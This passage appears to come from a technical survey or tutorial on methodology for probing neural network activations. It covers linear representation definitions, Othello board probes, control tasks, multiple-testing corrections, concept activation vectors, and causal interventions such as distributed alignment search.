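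A full quadratic probe for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it can easily overfit. Restricting it to products of a few weighted sums of the coordinates keeps it small, and this restriction still works after a linear change of coordinates. Restricting it to a few products of individual coordinates also keeps it small, but fails after such a change. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept the same choice of 50 products of individual coordinates, the probe's predictions became far worse than a constant guess.

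One could reasonably object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the network people have. Yao, Li and Liu accept this, but reply that this fact concerns those weights and the training that produced them, so researchers should check that it holds across training runs before generalizing. A monitor for a single frozen network can rely on a region in that network's coordinates, because those coordinates won't change. Comparing how smoothly two networks, or two layers of the same network, encode stripes requires a common way of setting the scale.

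## How should a claim of encoding be tested on activations?

The choice of coordinates is only one of the things a researcher has to settle before testing whether a network encodes a concept. Besides the model, layer, concept and data that Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to specify, their formal definition requires a loss, which scores each prediction, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the highest average loss that still counts as success. The concept is linearly represented if some weights $W$ and constants $b$ satisfy

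$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $y(x)$ is the correct label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires an accuracy of at least 90%.

They target the looser claim that networks represent "some" concepts as directions. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept wasn't one of the "some". The looser claim is popular. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers from 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023. Many of those papers use the claim to justify a method without testing it on the layer and concept they study. A concept's name can also mislead, because studies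 may use the same name for different things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. For example, one study of "gender" examined whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another examined bias in sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question".

The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, so a claim of encoding is easier to confirm than to refute. One probe that meets the tolerance on new data is good evidence for the claim, but a probe that doesn't may be badly fitted. A convincing negative result needs either several fitting methods that all fail or a direct argument, such as showing that the class means coincide.

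### Black stones or my stones?

The Othello experiment from the first section shows how much depends on the labelling rule. A small language model learned to predict legal moves from records of earlier moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. Their probes put each square in one of three classes:

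| Method | Labels | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest label, without activations | black, white, empty | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A stone is "mine" if it has the colour of the player whose turn it is. It is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Stripes follow the same pattern in the four clusters of animals. If one coordinate records whether the stone is "mine" or "yours" and another records whose turn it is, a linear probe can't read the stone's colour from them.

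The 75% fits this explanation. Averaged over a full game, about 54% of the squares have a stone, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each stone at random would score about 73%.

So with a tolerance of 1%, the model linearly represents the board as "mine" and "yours", but not as black and white. The nonlinear probe can itself combine two linear features, so its success doesn't show that colour has a curved representation.

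A researcher who tries fifty labelling rules will probably find one that works well on the examples at hand. In this case there was an independent reason for the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which stones belong to the player and which to the opponent. That study found nearly the same accuracies, between 90.8% and 99.5%.

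### The order of the steps

Once the claim is specific, each step of the test guards against a different mistake:

| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Match the positive and negative examples in everything but the concept | The probe detects something that merely accompanies the concept |
| Choose the probe and its settings on validation data | The best of many attempts looks good by luck |
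| Score the chosen probe on held-out data | The probe has memorised its training examples |
| Repeat the test with other labels, an untrained network and the raw input | The score would be as high without a learned encoding of the concept |
| Try the probe on a different kind of data | The pattern exists only in the original data |

### Examples that differ only in the concept

The negative examples affect what a probe detects as much as the positive ones do. In the film-review experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar, all the negative sentences came from poems, so the classifier may have learned to tell verse from prose. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, avoided this problem by taking 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful posts from a single collection of tweets about the 2020 US election, so that differences in platform, period or general topic couldn't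 separate the two groups.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that the choice of negative examples can change a concept activation vector's meaning. They trained an image classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for signs that doctors look for. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors classified test images with only 50 to 65% accuracy. With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But vectors for opposite signs were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive cosine similarity only with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" (0.11).

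Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the opposite signs shared a negative set. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each vector is the mean of its positive examples minus the mean of its negative ones, and that all these means have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. With separate negative sets, the cosine between two concept vectors is 0. With a shared negative mean $\mu_0$, it is

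$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_2-\mu_0)}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2-\mu_0\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\mu_0\rVert^2}{2\lVert\mu_0\rVert^2}=\frac12$$

Both vectors point away from the same place, so both partly represent "has visible vascular structures". A better test of whether a network distinguishes regular structures from irregular ones would use examples of regular structures as the positive set and examples of irregular ones as the negative set, or the reverse.

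Concepts that occur together cause a related problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained a separate network on each of three versions of the data. When colour and shape varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

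Entanglement can produce wrong explanations. In the version where only triangles were red, the network's score for "striped triangle" appeared to be sensitive to red. But the network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on colour. The vector for red was partly a vector for triangles. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines with each other, so "red" also partly meant "not blue" and "not green". Refitting the vector on examples in which two concepts vary independently can show whether the network or the example set ties them together.

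### Choosing and scoring the probe

A researcher choosing a kernel, a penalty or a layer needs three sets of examples: one to fit each candidate probe, one to choose among them and one to test the chosen probe. For their Othello probes, Nanda and colleagues used 3.5 million games for training, 512 for validation and 1,000 for the final test.

Choosing the best of several probes by their scores on the final test set inflates the reported score. A useless probe gets 50% of 100 balanced examples right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten such probes would average about 58% if their errors were independent, and the best of 32, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, would average about 60%. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

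A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of training examples. If accuracy is still rising as examples are added, a low score is weak evidence about the layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend collecting examples until accuracy levels off. On handwritten digits, their region classifiers stopped improving beyond about 200 examples of each kind.

Held-out examples also have to be independent of the training examples and of each other. Suppose 100 test sentences come from 20 templates, five from each, and the probe gets either all five sentences from a template right or all five wrong. A score of 60% then means it got 12 templates right out of 20, and flipping a coin for each template would do at least that well 25% of the time.

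### How many correct answers are enough?

If 100 balanced test examples are independent, a probe that guesses gets at least $k$ of them right with probability

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\frac{1}{2^{100}}$$

For $k=60$ this is about 0.03, which passes the customary threshold of 0.05. But studies seldom test one concept. The bird experiments covered 112, and the last column gives the number of false alarms to expect if the layer encoded none of them:

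| Correct out of 100 | Probability by guessing | Expected among 112 useless concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.028 | 3.2 |
| 65 | 0.0018 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 0.00044 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 60%, a researcher testing 112 concepts would expect about three to pass by chance even if none were encoded. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false discovery would be 96%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/112, or 0.00045, so a concept needs at least 67 correct answers to pass.

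A *permutation test* avoids assuming a particular formula for chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe, records the new score, and repeats this $B$ times. If $m$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, then

$$p=\frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar used only 25 shuffles per bird concept because refitting is slow in layers with so many dimensions, so their $p$ couldn't fall below 1/26, or 0.038. A useless concept would score higher than all 25 shuffles about one time in 26, so 112 useless concepts would give about four false positives. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 2,239 shuffles per concept. For the digits and heartbeats they used 100 shuffles, which is enough to correct for four concepts at one layer (1/101 is less than 0.05/4) but not at several layers.

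This doesn't overturn their main result. In the last hidden layer, the average accuracy was 93%, and all 112 concepts had higher accuracy than any of their shuffles. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is milder, limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. With $p=1/26$ for each success, it accepts the successes if there are at least 87, so it accepts all 112. The test's coarseness matters more for the earlier layers, where some concepts failed and others may have passed by luck.

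Beating chance is also much weaker than meeting a useful tolerance. With 10,000 test examples, an accuracy of 51% has a $p$ of about 0.02, yet a probe that is wrong 49% of the time is nearly worthless. The test should therefore use the tolerance from the original claim. If the claim is that accuracy exceeds 90%, a score of 93 out of 100 isn't enough to establish it, because a probe whose true accuracy is exactly 90% scores at least that high about 21% of the time. That probability falls below 5% at 96 correct out of 100, or at about 92% with 1,000 examples.

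A small $p$ is evidence against only the null hypothesis that the researcher chose to test. For example, Lee and colleagues note that rejecting the hypothesis that activations follow a normal distribution provides little evidence that any concept is represented linearly. Similarly, a test that shuffles labels can rule out that the labels are unrelated to the activations, but not that a confounding feature connects them.

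A large $p$ doesn't show that a concept is absent. Ponde and colleagues compared the spread of activations for hateful and non-hateful tweets with 1,000 shuffles and got $p=0.025$ for one language model and 0.130 for another. With three pairs of topics and two models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.008, so neither result passes. Tweets of different kinds were also only 1.012 times as far apart as tweets of the same kind. They conclude that the representations contain no reliable signal of the difference. But they didn't fit a probe, and a probe can find a concept that barely affects distances. In the earlier example of two clouds in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio of ordinary distances was only about 1.002, although a single threshold separated the clouds almost perfectly.

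### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well even on held-out data by memorising which label goes with each word. For example, the word "dog" may occur in both the training and test sentences for a part-of-speech probe. The probe could then label "dog" correctly in both by learning to map that word to "noun", without finding anything in the activations that nouns have in common.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memorising could go. They devised the *control task* that Voita and Titov later reused, in which every distinct word has a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Shuffling every label separately wouldn't serve this purpose, because nothing learned from such labels would carry over to new sentences. The control labels do carry over, but only for words that the probe has already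 met. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested several probes on the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, the 2018 language model from the earlier section on information:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
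| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real labels, against the linear probe's 97.2%, but it scored more than 21 points higher than the linear probe on the random labels. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons greatly widened the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, usually didn't help.

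The flexible probe also often labelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task is due only to the probe. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% when words were assigned random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. If the activations identify each word, they also contain what a probe needs to look up that word's random label. Control accuracy therefore reflects both how easily words can be recognised from a layer and how much the probe can memorise. Voita and Titov also report that selectivity depends on the probe's settings, and that their description-length method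 doesn't require tuning them.

The objection is correct, but it affects how selectivity should be interpreted more than how useful it is. Low selectivity means that the probe could have got its score by recognising words, whether the probe or the layer makes that easy. The layer may still encode the concept. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

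Other data need other controls, because probes can exploit shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how much a probe can gain from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position can't explain the difference between the real probe and the control. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

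### Random groupings, untrained networks and raw inputs

Researchers can apply the same idea to image classifiers by randomly grouping classes instead of words. The concept "loop", for example, covered five of the ten digits. There are 126 ways to split ten digits into two groups of five, so a researcher could fit the same classifier to each split. If most splits score as well as "loop", the result shows only that the layer distinguishes the digits. Even if "loop" scores highest, $p$ is 1/126, or about 0.008, which is reasonable evidence if the researcher tests one concept but not if they test dozens. With 200 species of birds, there are far too many groupings to try them all, but the researcher could test a random sample of groupings, each with as many species as the concept covers.

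Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether learning produced the encoding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper warns that probing and other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and argues for testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

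A probe can be about equally accurate on trained and untrained layers even when its selectivity differs widely. Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech in a version of ELMo that kept the trained vectors for single words but randomised the layers that combine them. A linear probe was 96.3% accurate on the random layers, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the second trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words in the trained one. They also cite earlier work in which probes did much better on trained networks than on untrained ones when given fewer training examples, so the comparison is worth making at several training-set sizes.

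A baseline can also be too easy to beat. For Othello, a linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored 34 to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score about 46% over a full game, so the probe was probably badly fitted. The guess that uses no activations scored 61.8%, which makes it a more demanding baseline.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar baseline for small networks that track a changing state, such as the order of three objects after a series of swaps. There are six possible orders, so a uniformly random guess is right 16.7% of the time. The best guess based only on position in the sequence is right 17.7% of the time. When the researchers shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, the probes scored between 17.5% and 17.9%, close to this baseline, as expected. On real labels, the lowest score for this task was 93.8%.

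Researchers should also run the same test on the raw input, especially in cases like the prostate cancer study, where the input already determined the grades. For text, a comparable baseline is a probe that uses only which words occur in each sentence.

### Other layers and other data

A vector that works at one layer need not have an equivalent at the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors *consistent* if adding the first at an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at a later one. Let $q$ be the part of the network between the two layers. For every activation $h$, consistency requires

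$$q(h+v_1)=q(h)+v_2$$

This is possible if $q$ is linear, but a single ReLU can prevent it. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no fixed $v_2$ matches both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if $q$ is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats with every step of $v_1$, which is unlikely in practice. In an image classifier, they couldn't find a consistent pair for "striped" even when they optimised the second vector to be consistent with the first.

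Their results on concept sensitivity sometimes differed between layers. In the network for coloured shapes, probes for shapes were at least 93% accurate at every layer tested, but for one class, the vector for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. They scored agreement from 0, when layers split evenly between positive and negative, to 1, when all agreed. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for photographs, but 23% and 14% of the combinations of class and concept, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers. If the results disagree, "the network's representation of crosses" doesn't refer to a single representation, so the claim has to specify a layer.

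The hardest test is to try the probe on a different kind of data. In early layers, truth probes that worked on affirmative sentences reversed the labels for sentences with "not", and many directions for "three" found on one type of image didn't work on another. Smaller changes can matter too. In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved its accuracy, so the vector from the original examples probably captured location as well as the concept.

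A probe's failure on a new distribution of inputs doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned only the original distribution. But it does limit how the probe can be used. If a lie detector works only on short statements about geography, its developers should claim only that the layer encodes truth for such statements, and they have no reason to trust the detector in a conversation about medicine.

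## Must the model use a concept for it to count as encoded?

A probe can read a concept perfectly from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use the concept. In the earlier example with four clusters of animals, adding a third neuron for zebras let a probe read stripes perfectly, but the neuron's outgoing weights were zero, so later layers couldn't use it.

Lee and colleagues separate two claims, *representation formation* and *representation use*. Formation means that the computation from the input to the activation $h$ has made the concept readable at the chosen layer. Use means that later layers rely on the concept when computing the output from $h$. The previous section's definition of linear representation covers only formation.

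The second half of their definition covers use. It applies to a representation that meets the first half and a specified *intervention* $\mathcal{I}$, a rule for altering activations. The model uses the representation if replacing $h$ with $\mathcal{I}(h)$ changes the output as the altered concept should. For example, if the intervention changes the encoded number of a sentence's subject from singular to plural, the model should write "are" instead of "is".

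### TCAV depends on later layers and TCAR doesn't

The two scores that Crabbé and van der Schaar compared differ in this respect. Let $w^c$ be the concept activation vector, $l_k(h)$ the probability that the later layers give to class $k$, and $\mathcal{D}_k$ the examples of that class. The sensitivity of the class to the concept for an input $x$ is

$$S^c_k(x)=w^c\cdot\nabla l_k(g(x))$$

and the two scores are

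$$\text{TCAV}^c_k=\frac{|\{x\in\mathcal{D}_k: S^c_k(x)>0\}|}{|\mathcal{D}_k|},\qquad \text{TCAR}^c_k=\frac{|g(\mathcal{D}_k)\cap\mathcal{H}^c|}{|\mathcal{D}_k|}$$

The bars denote the number of examples in a set. TCAV depends on $l$, the function that the later layers compute, but TCAR depends only on $g$ and the concept's region $\mathcal{H}^c$, so retraining all the later layers couldn't change TCAR.

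Suppose a second network has the same four clusters, but its later layers only compute the probability that a photograph belongs to the class "tiger or cow". This probability rises with the second coordinate and doesn't depend on the first. For the concept "cat", the class has a TCAR of 0.5, because half its members are tigers. With the concept vector (1, 0), every sensitivity is zero, so TCAV is 0, which is correct because the network's output doesn't depend on whether an animal is a cat.

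But (1, 0.5) also separates cats from the other animals perfectly. With that vector, every sensitivity is positive and TCAV is 1. A vector that separates examples of a concept from other examples may also point partly along something else that the network uses. So although TCAV depends on the later layers, it doesn't reliably test whether they use the concept.

### Removing a concept

Another way to test for use is to delete the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property such as part of speech from language models' representations, passed the rest to the layer that predicts words, and measured the effect on the predictions. Deleting any part of an activation can impair the predictions, so they also removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison. They found that the models did not necessarily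 use a property to predict words, even when probes could read it accurately.

A removal test can miss a concept that the model uses. Linear erasure of stripes would leave the four clusters unchanged, because the class means are already equal. So the output would stay the same even if the later layers only detected stripes.

Removing a concept can also delete other information. Erasing "cat" from the four clusters deletes the first coordinate, which moves tigers and cows to (0, 1) and lions and zebras to (0, −1). The network that names the animals then falls from 100% accuracy to 50%, but this doesn't prove that it used "cat", because deleting the coordinate also destroyed all the information about stripes. The network now confuses tigers with cows. If it had lost only "cat", it would confuse tigers with zebras, which are also striped.

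### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a definition that addresses this problem. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
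- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A probe that succeeds on held-out data shows that a concept can be decoded from the representations. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention that makes probes for that concept less certain but leaves the predictions of probes for other concepts roughly unchanged. Erasing "cat" from the four clusters fails this condition, because a quadratic probe could detect stripes before the erasure but not after.

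The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing grammatical number changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses number. A change to 99% "was" would not be evidence of this, because "was" is singular too.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the activation instead of deleting information from it. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it is treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation misrepresented the word.

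These tests can't be carried out in full, because nobody can check every other property. The first condition should also apply to every successful probe that might resemble how the later layers read the activation. Harding suggests that such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary but doesn't give a full list, so the problem of choosing a predictive family arises here too.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third criterion as redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its general account. The correction test is still worth keeping, because an intervention that merely damages a network is much less likely to correct wrong answers than to make correct ones worse.

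### Swapping part of an activation

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of an activation with the same part from another input. Geiger and colleagues use it to test for *causal abstraction*, a match between a network and a simpler algorithm with named intermediate variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that they took from this work. The input has four items, and the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both fail to match:

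$$(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$$

One algorithm for this first computes a variable, "the first pair matches". The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base input, such as A A B B, and a source input, such as C D E F. The correct answer to both is "yes".
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable its value from the source. The first pair now counts as not matching while the second still matches, so the answer becomes "no".
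3. Run the network on the base, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from the source.
4. Check whether the network now answers "no" as well.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. High accuracy is better evidence than a drop in performance after deletion, because the algorithm predicts a particular answer, which neither input in this example gives by itself.

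The researcher still has to find the right part of the activation. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns a rotation $R$ of the activation and swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates:

$$h'=R^\top\big[(I-\Pi)Rh_{\text{base}}+\Pi Rh_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

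### An experiment on names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied DAS to GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

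Makelov and colleagues paired each text with a version in which the two names in the opening sentence had changed places. "Mary" is correct for both, but the repeated name is in a different position. They then looked for a single direction $v$, of length 1, that carries the position, and copied the value along it from text $A$ into text $B$:

$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

If $v$ carries the position, the altered model should attend to the wrong name and output "John". Unaltered, GPT-2 gives the correct name an average log-odds lead of about 3.5 over the wrong one, or 33 to 1. The table shows the percentage of this lead that each replacement removed. Above 100%, the wrong name took the lead. All replacements are in layer 8 at the last token.

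| What they replaced | Lead removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the feedforward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All hidden neurons of the feedforward network | −8% | 0.0% |

For a text with the average lead, the first replacement changes the odds from 33 to 1 for "Mary" to about 4 to 1 for "John". The direction lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, so this change is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

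The results for the feedforward network look contradictory. Copying one direction removed almost half the lead, but copying all 3,072 hidden neurons, which includes that direction, removed none of it.

### Dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues explain the contradiction with a tiny network that copies its input. It maps $x$ to three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. They call the $h_1$ direction *disconnected* because the output doesn't depend on it. They call the $h_2$ direction *dormant* because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

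Copying the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, which the output ignores. The copying formula turns half of that difference into a change in $h_2$, which makes the direction appear to carry the input. No input produces the activation (3, 2, 1). Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the larger replacement has no effect, as in GPT-2.

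The feedforward network in GPT-2 Small passes its 3,072 hidden numbers through a matrix that outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the feedforward direction, copying the rest reduced the lead by only 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. Activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, which Wu and colleagues regard as an ordinary fact about a network's geometry. They also consider 4.2% a failure to find any structure, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these texts right. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead, because several components often share a signal and three effects of this size together would change the answer.

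Wu and colleagues also apply the test to $h_3$, which obviously carries the signal in the tiny network. After they remove its disconnected part, copying 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so $h_3$ seems to fail the test even though it is a correct answer. But they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the copying formula requires. If we do, the output is 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so both pass, and the test can't distinguish them in a network with a single output.

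Replacing the whole component is a more convincing check, because it doesn't require splitting the direction into parts. If replacing one direction has an effect and replacing the whole component has none, the effect probably comes from a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. The component might instead contain two signals that usually cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that the same pattern would appear in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate in this way.

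### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues allowed any invertible function $\phi$, which they call an *alignment map*. A researcher applies $\phi$ to both activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary activation. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, there is an alignment map that perfectly matches any given network that solves a task to any given algorithm for that task.

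The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that different inputs always have different activations, so the map can identify the input from its activation and output the value the algorithm's variable should have. The second is that, at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some activation. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can therefore return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and that it solves the task.

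Mutual information was also too permissive, because when different inputs produce different activations, the activations preserve everything about the input, including any concept that can be computed from it. Requiring an intervention doesn't solve the problem if the alignment map can do the computation itself.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. On a task with names like the one above, they reached 100% on untrained language models. They also matched two small trained models well, though those models had never learned the task. In a larger model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

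A test on new data exposed at least some of this, because the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Restricting it to linear functions makes sense if there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly, but then the experiment can't also be evidence for that assumption. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. A claim that a model uses a concept therefore needs the same safeguards as a claim about a probe: a stated family of maps, an untrained network for comparison and a test on different data.

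### Concepts that the model doesn't use

An intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that a concept is unused. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which normally inactive components take over when a researcher disables another component. Baker and colleagues add that a state can affect memory without visibly affecting behaviour.

Even when a representation clearly affects behavior, we may not be able to tell which concept it encodes. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about exactly what the region represents.

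These difficulties are one reason to define encoding by the arrangement of activations alone. Another is that people often want to read a concept for their own purposes. Baker and colleagues give the example of adapting a trained network to a new task, where it doesn't matter whether the network used the information before. Similarly, if the third neuron in the animal network outputs 1 for zebras, someone monitoring the network can use that neuron to detect stripes, although the network itself doesn't. If encoding required use, this layer wouldn't count as encoding stripes linearly, even though a linear probe reads them without error.

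It therefore seems better to treat the claim that a model uses a concept as separate from the claim that it encodes the concept. Anyone who wants to steer a model or explain its mistakes needs evidence for both. Use also matters to people who run monitors, because a network can lose a concept it doesn't use without any change in its behaviour. For example, if further training penalizes large weights, it could shrink the zebra neuron's incoming weights to zero. The network would still name every animal correctly, but the monitor would stop detecting zebras.
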